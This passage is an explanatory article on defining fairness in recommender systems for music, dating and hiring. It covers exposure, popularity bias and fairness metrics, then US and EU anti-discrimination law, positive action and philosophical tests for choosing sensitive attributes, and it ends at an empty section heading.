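# Defining fairness in recommender systems where the law sets no rule: choosing attributes, goals and metrics

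## How recommender systems distribute attention, and what fairness can mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items or people to show to each user. Such systems fill the home page of a music service, the stack of profiles on a dating app, and the list of candidates that a recruiter sees on a professional network. They exist because catalogues are far larger than anyone could browse. *TGR* (2026), a paper by engineers at the Chinese company Tencent, describes news, video and music services that choose from tens to hundreds of millions of items in a fraction of a second. The screen has room for only a handful, and the user is unlikely to see anything else at that moment. Researchers who work on fairness in recommender systems study who gets into that handful, how well the selection serves different people, and which of the resulting differences are wrong.

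### How the list comes about

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) breaks recommendation into predicting how relevant each item is to the user, sorting the items by that prediction, and presenting the top of the sorted list. Relevance here means the system's estimate of how well an item suits a user, based mostly on past behaviour. Spotify lists searching, listening, skipping and saving among the actions that shape a listener's "taste profile". The dating app Tinder uses Likes and Nopes, its names for approving or refusing a profile, and also suggests people whose photos resemble those a member has Liked. A common technique, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. If two listeners share most of their favourite artists, the software suggests to each what only the other has played.

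Large platforms cannot run their best model over the whole catalogue at every request, so for about a decade they have worked in stages. The first step uses little computation to retrieve some candidates, a more computationally demanding model scores and ranks them, and a last step reranks the result, for instance to add variety. Tencent and several other companies are now replacing some or all of these stages with a single generative model that composes the list directly. Attention stays just as scarce, since a generated list also has only one first position. But the change may remove the separate reranking step, which is a convenient place to intervene. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a long survey of the field, describes reranking as a common way to improve certain types of fairness.

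The user's response to the list then becomes data for the next round of training. *Recommender Systems*, a 2023 primer, uses the term "feedback loop" for any case where a system uses data from users' interactions with its own output. Suppose a listener would enjoy two songs equally, but the software ranks one first and the other fortieth. The first collects plays, partly because people look at the top of a list and rarely further down, a habit researchers call position bias. Those plays raise its estimated relevance, which puts it near the top again. The other song gets no plays, and the data make it hard to tell whether nobody wanted it or nobody saw it. Some systems therefore add controlled randomness to find out how neglected items would do.

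### Users, providers and exposure

Two groups have a direct stake in the list, users and providers. The user (called the "consumer" in much of the literature) receives the recommendations, and the provider is the person or organisation whose item, content or profile the system recommends. In music, the listener is the user and the artist is a provider. In hiring, the roles depend on the product. A recruiter searching for candidates is a user and the candidates are providers, but when the same platform suggests vacancies to a job-seeker, the job-seeker is the user and the employer is the provider. On a dating app, every member is both a user and a provider.

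Dating and hiring also differ from music in that the person recommended can refuse, by ignoring a message or declining an interview. A system that recommends people to each other and succeeds only if both accept is called a reciprocal recommender. Justin McLeod, the founder of the dating app Hinge, told Fortune (2024) that the app tracks whom a member likes and who likes that member back, and gives the two equal weight. Other people's tastes therefore affect both whom a member sees and who sees that member.

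Other parties also have a stake in recommendations. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) include songwriters, who earn royalties when a listener plays someone else's recording of their song, and the agencies that police discrimination in hiring, whose requirements bind a job platform even if the agencies never use it. The company that runs the system has its own interests too. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, an artist or label can mark a song as a priority, which makes the system more likely to recommend it, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams in the parts of the service where the mode is active.

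Users mostly want good recommendations, while providers want exposure, which is the attention an item or profile can expect given how often and how high the system shows it. Exposure differs from the goods studied in most older research on algorithmic fairness, which developed around decisions such as loans. A bank with enough money can approve every applicant who will repay, but a ranking cannot put everyone first, so a gain for one provider is a loss for another. A loan applicant gets only one decision, though, while a profile ranked tenth in one user's list may come first in the next user's. Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that exposure has to be judged over many lists, because no single list can be fair to everyone on it.

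They also point out that recommendation differs from lending in a way that matters a good deal for dating and music. Whether a borrower repays does not depend on which loan officer handled the file, and the bank can eventually check its prediction against the outcome. Whether a song is good or a person is attractive depends on the user who is judging, so there is no independent outcome to check against. An estimate of relevance can therefore match a user's behaviour accurately and still reproduce any prejudice in it.

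A recommender distributes attention, but the benefit of that attention depends on what other people do next, more in some domains than in others. In music, a play may count directly towards an artist's royalties. In hiring, a low rank makes a candidate less visible to recruiters and so lowers the odds of an interview, but a recruiter still has to read the application and an employer still has to make an offer. In dating, everything after the first look at a profile depends on the other person's choice. Equal attention can therefore lead to very unequal results, and the unequal responses then enter the training data. A team has to decide whether it is responsible only for how attention is distributed or also for what people do with it.

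### When a skew becomes an unfairness

Popularity bias is the most studied skew in these systems, and it shows why measuring a skew does not settle whether anyone has grounds for complaint. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) notes that popularity is uneven before any software is involved, because some products are better or cheaper and some songs appeal to more people. Popularity bias here means the tendency to show popular items more than their popularity warrants. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), another survey, reports simulations in which the feedback loop makes popular items steadily more popular and the rest less so.

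Simulations depend on assumptions about how people click, so a field test that Klimashevskaia and colleagues recount is stronger evidence. On a North American retailer's site, a recommender raised sales of niche items but raised sales of popular items more, and the overall diversity of sales fell. Niche sellers sold more than they would have without the recommender, but they lost ground to their larger rivals. The sales figures cannot settle which of these facts should decide whether the niche sellers were treated unfairly. Klimashevskaia and colleagues decline to call recommending popular items unfair in itself. A best-seller list is a reasonable thing to show a new user whose tastes are still unknown.

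Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish bias from fairness for this reason. Bias is a fact about a system or its data, a systematic departure from some target. Fairness is a judgement, by a moral, legal or ethical standard, about whether the way a system treats people is acceptable. Many biases harm nobody, and designers introduce some on purpose to offset others. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, cite an analysis of the listening records of 330,000 users of one music service, in which female artists made up 25 per cent of the music people played. Someone has to choose a target and defend it, because that figure is a bias if the target is half but may not be if the target is the share of women among the artists in the catalogue. The figure alone also doesn't show how much of any bias the recommender caused.

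Fairness can also be judged for groups or for individuals. Group fairness requires that groups, such as women and men, fare similarly. Individual fairness requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment, so it needs a measure of similarity. Pitoura and colleagues stress that this measure depends on the task, since two people may be similar as college applicants but not as borrowers. Rampisela observes that many researchers drop the similarity condition because nobody agrees on how to measure it, and instead measure how evenly a system treats everyone.

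Inequality between groups can be much lower than inequality between individual users. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) had language models recommend films, jobs and music artists, and measured inequality in recommendation quality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one party gets everything. For the best-performing model on the film data, inequality was 0.13 between groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and about 0.7 between individual users. Much of that gap arises because the model's ten suggestions included a film the user turned out to like for fewer than four users in ten. Most individuals therefore scored zero, and averaging over a group hides those zeros. A team that reports only inequality between groups cannot tell from that figure how many people within each group the system is failing.

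A harm of allocation occurs when something useful, such as exposure or good recommendations, is distributed unfairly. A harm of representation occurs when a system stereotypes, erases or demeans people, even if nobody loses a measurable benefit. The standard example is an image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men. The page gives a false picture of who runs companies, even though the women missing from it have not lost a job because of it. A hiring tool that ranks candidates from racial minorities too low can do both kinds of harm, because the candidates lose exposure and recruiters may come to believe that such candidates are rarer than they are. Most fairness metrics measure only harms of allocation. Rampisela mentions systems that score equally well on the usual measures for two groups of users but steer each group towards different items based on stereotypes. Comparing average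 quality would not reveal this problem.

### What hiring law supplies and other domains lack

In hiring, anti-discrimination law makes some of these choices for a team. It lists certain groups and forbids employers from putting people at a disadvantage for belonging to one of them. Pitoura and colleagues cite a study led by researchers at the University of Southern California, which found that Facebook's system showed certain job advertisements disproportionately to men or to women, following the existing balance of the sexes in each occupation. They summarise US law as letting advertisers target people by qualifications but not by protected categories. People can still dispute who is liable, or whether a given difference in qualifications explains the pattern, but the law already establishes that sex is relevant to check.

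A dating app may place members of one race lower in other people's lists because users have, on average, Liked fewer of their profiles, much as a hiring tool can learn from the choices of prejudiced recruiters. The law would give a hiring team its list of groups and the forbidden outcome, but for the dating app the law sets no rule, covers only part of the question or is disputed, so the app's team must choose both. It has to decide whether to check for differences by race, and then what the members of each group are owed: equal exposure, exposure in line with the Likes they can expect, or something else. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish harms that the law defines and forbids from those that are a matter of policy for the system's designer.

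A designer may also prefer to have no policy. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of practitioners at large technology companies, cites earlier research to note that organisations may avoid assessing fairness where the law doesn't require it, because they fear that finding a problem would increase their liability.

A protected attribute is a characteristic that a law names as a forbidden ground of discrimination in the domain at hand. A sensitive attribute is any characteristic that a team chooses to check for unfairness, whether or not a law protects it. Race is a protected attribute in hiring, but on a dating app it may be only a sensitive one, and only if a team chooses to check it. The size of an artist's following can be a sensitive attribute on a music service, though no discrimination statute mentions it. Many authors, including Pitoura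 and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably, which makes a team's own choice look like a legal duty, or makes the absence of a legal duty look like a reason not to check for unfairness.

Leaving an attribute out of the software does not ensure fairness either, because other data can stand in for it, as a postcode does where most residents of a neighbourhood belong to one ethnic group. Tinder states that its algorithm does not track ethnicity or religion, but it also matches people by the similarity of their photos, which may well carry cues to ethnicity. Tinder's statement covers what goes into the system, and only measurement can show how exposure is distributed across ethnic groups.

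A team not covered by hiring law therefore has to make a series of decisions in the right order. It first establishes where the law does apply, because no later choice can override that. It then selects the sensitive attributes and writes down a fairness goal, a statement in words of who is owed what. After that, it picks a fairness metric, a formula that scores how far the system departs from the goal. A team that starts from the metric adopts whatever goal the formula implies. If the metric was built for another domain, the team checks whether its assumptions still hold. It also needs a way to measure fairness, often without knowing anyone's race or gender. Because each of these choices favours some people over others, the team also has to settle who makes them and who gets a say.

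## Where anti-discrimination law applies and where it stops

Neither American nor European law puts a general duty on businesses to be fair. Each anti-discrimination statute covers only certain actors, areas of life, characteristics and kinds of conduct. To find out whether a statute applies to its recommender, a team has to check all four, because a complaint must satisfy all of them under the same statute. For example, a law on race in hiring does not cover how a dating app treats its users, and a law that does cover dating apps may still permit the conduct a user complains about.

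The conduct test is the hardest to apply to recommenders. Direct discrimination (close to "disparate treatment" in US law) means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination (close to "disparate impact") means using a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A statute that prohibits only direct discrimination probably does not cover a racial skew that the software learned from users' behaviour without race as an input.

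### Race in a job recommender and in a dating recommender

The main US statute on hiring discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that challenges the usual reading of part of the statute, Title VII binds employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, and prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Software that ranks candidates for recruiters clearly falls within the statute's domain.

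The actor test is less certain, because the company that builds the ranking is often not the one that hires. An employer is legally responsible for its own hiring whatever software it buys, but whether the vendor is also responsible depends on the facts. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a federal district court in California rejected the argument that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, was an employment agency, but let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

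Title VII covers both intentional discrimination and neutral practices that have a disparate impact. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), an employer required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was closely related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without intent to discriminate. Since Congress amended the statute in 1991, a disparate-impact claim has had three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

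Suppose a job recommender ranks Black candidates low because it learned from recruiters' past clicks. A claimant would have to show that the ranking caused the disparity, separately from the rest of the hiring process. On the traditional reading of the second step, the employer would have to show that the ranking relates to job performance, not just that it predicts clicks accurately. The claimant could then propose a model trained on better evidence of who does the work well.

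A dating recommender with the same skew falls outside the domains covered by Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. Title II of the 1964 Act forbids racial discrimination in "public accommodations", but it lists hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places. In Noah v. AOL Time Warner (2003), a federal court in Virginia held that online chat rooms were not such a place. A dater therefore has little basis for a claim under any of the three best-known civil-rights statutes.

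### Customers' preferences and daters' preferences

Under Title VII, an employer cannot justify racial discrimination by citing its customers' preferences, even if it has no prejudice of its own. If it could, the law would protect people least where prejudice was most common. Title VII does let an employer select by religion, sex or national origin where that trait is a genuine qualification for the job, but this exception does not cover race. In Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center (2010), a nursing home in Indiana kept a Black nursing assistant away from residents who had asked for white staff. The home said it was respecting the residents' wishes, but a federal appeals court held that the practice violated Title VII.

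The residents broke no law, because Title VII binds the employer and not the people it serves. A dater who turns down everyone of a certain race is in the same position. No anti-discrimination statute governs whom private people date, and one that did would conflict with the constitutional protection of intimate relationships. The dater's freedom to act on a racial preference doesn't settle whether the app may act on it too, since the nursing home was not allowed to carry out its residents' preferences. That depends on whether a statute binds the app and whether the app can cite its users' freedom as a defence.

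### *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com*

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, issued the closest appellate ruling on that kind of borrowing in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012). Roommate.com ran a website for people looking for roommates. Users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and the site asked which of these traits they wanted in a roommate. It used the answers to match people and let them search listings by the same traits. Two fair-housing organisations sued under the federal Fair Housing Act and its Californian counterpart.

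The first dispute in the case was over immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that this immunity covered the free-text box, where users wrote whatever they liked, but not the compulsory questions, search filters or matching, because these were the company's own work. A dating app that asked for race and matched on it would face the same problem. An app that only learns from Likes has a better claim to immunity, since in Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group (2019) the same court protected a site whose software recommended discussion groups to users on neutral terms.

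Losing immunity left open whether Roommate.com had broken the law. The trial court ruled that it had, banned the questions and the matching, and awarded the plaintiffs nearly $495,000 in legal fees. The Ninth Circuit overturned the ruling, the ban and the fee award in 2012. It held that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to roommates, though it agreed that the site's conduct would clearly be a violation if the Act did apply.

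The Act forbids discrimination in the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which it defines as a building, or part of one, intended as a residence for one or more families. The judges thought it more natural to read this as an independent home than as a bedroom with use of the kitchen, and they doubted that Congress in the 1960s meant to make women accept male roommates. They admitted that the wider reading was possible, and that they would normally consider such a reading in a statute of this kind. They chose the narrower one because courts prefer to avoid a constitutional conflict where the text allows. The Constitution protects a freedom of intimate association, which depends on how small and selective a relationship is, what it is for, and whether it excludes others, and sharing a home easily qualified. Since choosing a roommate by sex was lawful, helping people to do so was lawful too. The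 company had no right of intimate association itself, but the court allowed it to rely on its users' right.

The ruling strongly supports daters' freedom to choose their partners, because the judges listed romantic partnership, along with close family, among the few relationships more intimate than that of roommates. It gives less support to dating apps, and even less where race is involved, because Roommate.com never asked about race. *Ninth Circuit holds that the Fair Housing Act does not regulate roommate choices*, a Harvard Law School note on the case, infers that advertising for a roommate of a particular race is probably lawful too, but adds that the court did not address the point.

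The company also won because the Act's ban on discriminatory advertising depends on the same word, "dwelling", so once shared homes fell outside that word, the website wasn't liable either. A statute that regulates the service a business provides might make an app liable even if every user's choice was lawful. Roommate.com was also carrying out preferences that its users had stated, whereas a recommender that hides Black profiles because it infers from other people's behaviour that a user won't like them is hardly carrying out that user's choice.

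The judges disagreed about whether California's statute covered roommates. Judge Ikuta pointed out in a partial dissent that the state had added an exemption in 1995 for people who advertise for a housemate of one sex, which suggests that the law had covered roommates all along. The majority replied that a later legislature's decision to add an exemption out of caution proves nothing about what the earlier legislature meant. California's courts may disagree with the majority, because a federal court's reading of a state statute does not bind them.

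### Is racial discrimination in dating recommendation simply legal in the US?

As people often say, anti-discrimination law does not cover the user's choice. Whether it covers the platform's conduct is less simple, because some older and broader laws also apply to private businesses.

Section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens have. The Supreme Court has applied it to private businesses since the 1970s, and it covers both the signing of a contract and its benefits. A paid subscription to a dating app is a contract, so a claim would be plausible if an app used race to give Black subscribers less exposure than white subscribers who paid the same. But the statute covers only intentional discrimination, and in Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media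 (2020) the Supreme Court required claimants to show that the harm would not have occurred but for race. An app that never used race and learned its ranking from Likes would probably not be liable under the statute.

State laws on public accommodations are often wider than the federal one. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers business establishments "of every kind whatsoever", and courts have applied it to dating apps. In Candelore v. Tinder (2018), a state appeals court let users sue over a higher price for people aged thirty and over. In Liapes v. Facebook (2023), another panel allowed a claim that Facebook had used age and gender to decide who saw insurance ads, partly through its own delivery algorithm. New Jersey's civil-rights authorities addressed matching itself in 2008, when eHarmony settled a complaint by agreeing to offer a service for same-sex couples. The Unruh Act generally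 requires intent, as section 1981 does. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act requires only a discriminatory effect, but a claimant would still have to show that an app is a public accommodation under it.

A platform would also have constitutional defences. In Claybrooks v. American Broadcasting Companies (2012), two Black men sued under section 1981 after they were not cast on the television programme *The Bachelor*. A federal court in Tennessee dismissed the case because the First Amendment protects casting decisions. A stack of profiles is less obviously a creative work than a television show, but an app's lawyers would probably make the same argument, along with the intimate association argument that worked for Roommate.com.

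In the US, an app runs a real legal risk if it puts race into the ranking itself. The risk is small, at least under federal law, if the ranking is race-blind but reproduces users' preferences. Race filters that users set are hard to classify. They resemble Roommate.com's searches, but there is no housing statute whose definition would settle the question. A team that is told "it's legal" should ask which of these designs that refers to.

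### US disparate-impact enforcement in late 2026

Even in hiring, protection against indirect discrimination is weaker than it was two years ago, because the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, acted on the order that September. In an internal memo, it told staff to close nearly all pending charges that rested only on disparate impact and to send the workers letters giving them 90 days to sue (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges*, 2025).

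In an opinion of June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the EEOC's long-standing guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office said the law should cover only practices that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. According to the Justice Department's summary of the new standard, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. This would matter greatly for recommenders, because a ranking that predicts recruiters' clicks may well count as useful to a business even if nobody has linked it to job performance.

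The opinion guides federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still be liable, though they should expect to see its arguments in court. Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) made much the same point about the executive order and the EEOC memo, which left the case law unchanged. Workers can still sue, but without the help of the EEOC's investigators, and a rejected candidate can rarely see how a ranking works. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the change in priorities, warning that employers are relying more on AI tools that can have biases built in, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

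More federal changes were pending in autumn 2026. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the source of the "four-fifths" rule of thumb. Final action was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to a regulatory agenda described in the National Law Review. In January, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed removing its disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to the courts, which have accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act. By contrast, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil-rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. NFHA (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, welcomed the guidance.

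A hiring team can no longer infer from a regulator's inaction that its ranking is lawful, because a private claimant or a state may still sue. The team also has less official guidance on how to show that a ranking is justified, so its position is a little closer to the dating team's.

### Europe's coverage, ground by ground

EU law covers more domains than US federal law, but its coverage varies by attribute. A 2000 directive forbids discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. A 2004 directive forbids sex discrimination in goods and services, with exceptions for media content, advertising and education. Religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation have EU-wide protection only in employment, and protection outside work depends on national law.

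| Law | Domain | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 40 |
| US federal | Housing | Yes | Yes | No |
| US federal | Listed public accommodations | Yes | No | No |
| EU | Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Goods and services | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | National law only |

In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to extend protection against discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation to goods and services. Every member state has to agree to it, and they have been deadlocked for most of the time since. In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Because the proposal is not law, a service that operates across Europe has to check the rules on these four grounds country by country.

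A member state can go further, as the Netherlands has. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the Dutch Equal Treatment Act also lists religion, belief, political affiliation, nationality, sexual orientation and marital status, and applies to businesses that offer goods or services. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, reads "service" broadly enough to include a dating app. In 2023 it told the dating app Breeze to prevent its algorithm from disadvantaging users by ethnicity, but accepted that users may choose dates by ethnicity. Dutch law thus separates the user's choice from the platform's conduct more clearly than US law does.

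In its decision of 18 February 2025 on Meta, the owner of Facebook, the Institute applied the same approach to job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries and looked at who saw them. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9 per cent of the showings for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic went to men, and 78.6 per cent of the showings for jobs such as preschool teacher went to women. Global Witness and a Dutch women's-rights foundation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, took the results to the Institute.

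The Institute held that these results created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, and that Meta had failed to rebut it. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the two organisations, reports that the Institute also found that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them. Meta has said that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, but the skew came from the algorithm learning from users' clicks rather than from advertisers' choices. The duty to monitor may matter more for other platforms than the finding of discrimination, because a company that has to look for a skew cannot argue that it did not know about one.

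The decision does not bind Meta. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that the Institute's decisions resemble court judgments but are advisory, so a court could disagree about the evidence or the law. The decision still carries weight because it is an official interpretation of a statute that implements EU directives, and other member states have laws that implement the same directives.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's regulation of online platforms, applies to recommenders directly, but its requirements differ from those of anti-discrimination law. All online platforms except small companies must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and make any choice of orderings they offer easy to use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a recommendation option that does not rely on profiling, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.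 They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, which under the regulation include harm to the right to non-discrimination.

Courts have begun to enforce the rules on user choice. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) describes a preliminary ruling of October 2025 that ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easy to reach and to stop automatically reversing a user's choice of feed. None of these rules sets a fairness goal. A music service could fully explain its criteria and still give female artists very little exposure. The duty to assess risks comes closer, but it applies only to the largest platforms, and the company still has to decide what counts as unfair exposure.

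### When a correction is itself a legal risk

A team that finds a skew may want to correct it by treating people differently by race or sex, which is direct discrimination. In the best-known US example, Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

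Federal agencies are now stricter than the Court was in that case. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a step that looks race-neutral to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. At the end of June 2026, the EEOC withdrew its affirmative action guidelines, which had been in effect for more than forty years. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains that this did not make voluntary plans illegal, but employers lost the protection that came with following the guidelines.

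Under EU law, a correction may count as "positive action", a measure that favours a disadvantaged group to make up for past discrimination. EU law permits positive action without requiring it, and the Court of Justice has interpreted it narrowly in employment. The Court struck down a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man, and accepted a similar rule only because it allowed an individual man's circumstances to change the outcome. It also rejected the appointment of a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues conclude in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) that many common corrections would fail these tests if courts treated them as quotas. An employer that lowers the pass mark for women until both sexes pass at the same rate treats a man and a woman with the same score differently. At most, a tie-breaker might survive,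 such as one that treats scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and prefers the under-represented group among them, provided that a person can override the result in practice.

But Weerts and colleagues doubt that courts should treat most corrections this way. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the system was neutral to begin with, which they reject for three reasons. The training data may mismeasure what matters, as when a model learns who is qualified from the decisions of recruiters who underrated women. The model may also be less accurate for a minority because it was trained on fewer examples from that group. And the rule that turns predictions into decisions always involves choices about whose errors matter. They conclude that repairing a faulty measurement or an inaccurate model prevents discrimination and so needs no special permission.

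The argument depends on evidence that the measurement is wrong. Women may score lower because recruiters underrated them or because unequal schooling and careers left fewer of them qualified. Usually both are possible, and the scores alone cannot distinguish between them. Forcing equal selection rates assumes that mismeasurement explains the whole gap. If it explains only half, the correction goes beyond fixing the error and becomes positive action. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer to fix the measurement itself, for example by training the model on a better measure of job performance.

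Such a fault is harder to find in dating, because a Like is the preference itself, whereas a recruiter's click can misjudge a candidate's ability to do the job. A dating team can still show that its model predicts badly for a minority or fails to show a particular user profiles they would have Liked, and the argument supports fixing these problems. Raising a group's exposure above what accurate predictions would give is closer to positive action and needs a different justification.

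In the US, such a correction may carry more legal risk than leaving the skew in place. Section 1981 protects white people too, as the Supreme Court held in McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation (1976), and it forbids only intentional discrimination. A race-blind ranking that places Black daters low probably does not violate it, but a ranking that uses race to raise them gives a white subscriber evidence of intent.

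## How to decide which attributes count

When no statute lists the attributes that count, a team has to justify its own list. A recommender treats people differently based on thousands of attributes, and most of them don't need scrutiny. If a music service plays fewer slow songs in the morning, the people who record slow songs lose some exposure, but hardly anyone would say the service discriminated against them. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what distinguishes attributes like race and sex from attributes like tempo.

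The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a broad definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Any trait can count under that definition, even having been born in a pink hospital, an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Most philosophers want a narrower test because they are trying to say when treating people differently is wrong. A team choosing sensitive attributes only has to decide what is worth measuring. It can act on a weaker reason than a court would need because measuring an attribute doesn't involve accusing anyone. The team still needs some reason to include each attribute, since every addition costs money, may require personal data and adds another chance of a false alarm.

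### Irrelevance and lack of control

Irrelevance is neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination, though most people would say race shouldn't count in hiring because it has nothing to do with how well someone does the job. An employer who settles a close contest by flipping a coin relies on something irrelevant without discriminating against the loser. A restaurant owner with racist customers may lose money by hiring Black waiters, which makes race relevant to profit, yet refusing to hire them is still discrimination. Someone who defends the relevance test can reply that the attribute has to be relevant to a legitimate purpose, and that pleasing racists isn't one. That seems right, but we then need a separate account of which purposes are legitimate.

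Recommenders make the problem worse, because engineers build them to find whatever predicts users' behaviour. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) argues that machine learning can make almost any attribute look relevant. If people who like the colour green happen to repay their loans, liking green becomes relevant to lending. A rule that allowed every relevant attribute would therefore allow almost any attribute. On a dating app, race is relevant in this sense whenever it predicts Likes.

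Another common reason to count an attribute is that people shouldn't lose out because of something they did not choose and cannot change, such as their race. Lack of control strengthens a claim that has other support, since people who can't change the attribute can't escape the disadvantage, but it isn't enough by itself. Nearly everyone also wants to protect religion and pregnancy, which can be matters of choice. The usual reply is to add choices so important that nobody should have to give them up to get a job. That covers religion, but it doesn't exclude unchosen traits that seem fair to consider. Nobody chooses their singing voice, for example, and a music service that favours good singers wrongs no one.

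### Salience, disadvantage and accumulation

In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) focuses mainly on "group discrimination", which means treating people differently because they belong to different socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if apparent membership of it affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life. Race and sex affect encounters at work, in shops and with the police, while eye colour hardly matters anywhere.

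One counterexample is the US law that forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate by genetic information. People with a gene for some disease are not a group that others would recognise in everyday life, yet refusing them a job because of the gene seems wrong. According to Wachter, the philosopher Sophia Moreau holds that mistreating a random set of people can be wrong without being discrimination in the legal sense. On this view, the definition can stand, but a team deciding which attributes to check still has reason to care about such mistreatment, whether or not it counts as discrimination.

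Advantaged groups can be salient too, so under this criterion a service can discriminate against men. Other philosophers hold that only groups with a history of disadvantage, or those who are among the worst off now, can be discriminated against. Suppose a job recommender shows men fewer nursing vacancies and women fewer engineering vacancies. A team that uses salience has equal reason to check both gaps, while a team that uses history of disadvantage has more reason to check the engineering gap.

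The narrower view faces two objections. The first is that requiring a history of disadvantage excludes groups whose disadvantage is new. The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan answers this by dropping the requirement and looking for disadvantage that is substantial, likely to last, and usually suffered in more than one area of life. The second objection is harder to answer. Low intelligence tends to go with poverty, yet few people think a university discriminates by selecting for intelligence. Probably the best answer is to consider relevance again, since academic ability is what a university has most reason to look for.

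Disadvantage accumulates across the several areas of life Khaitan mentions. A rejection matters much more if landlords, lenders and employers all turn away the same people than if those people can go elsewhere. Software can strengthen this pattern. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, cites growing evidence that predictive algorithms forecast bad outcomes, such as falling behind on a loan, far more often for members of disadvantaged groups. This can happen even when the forecasts are equally accurate for every group.

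Critics reply that one employer adds very little to a society-wide pattern, and that governments should deal with the pattern anyway. The first objection is weak for large platforms. A job platform may rank the same candidate for thousands of employers, while a prejudiced landlord controls a few flats. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom Wachter quotes, similarly argue that arbitrary decisions need justifying once they happen at scale. The second objection is stronger, especially for a small company. It limits how much a company must do to correct the pattern, but it's a poor reason for not finding out whether the company is adding to it.

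### Demeaning treatment

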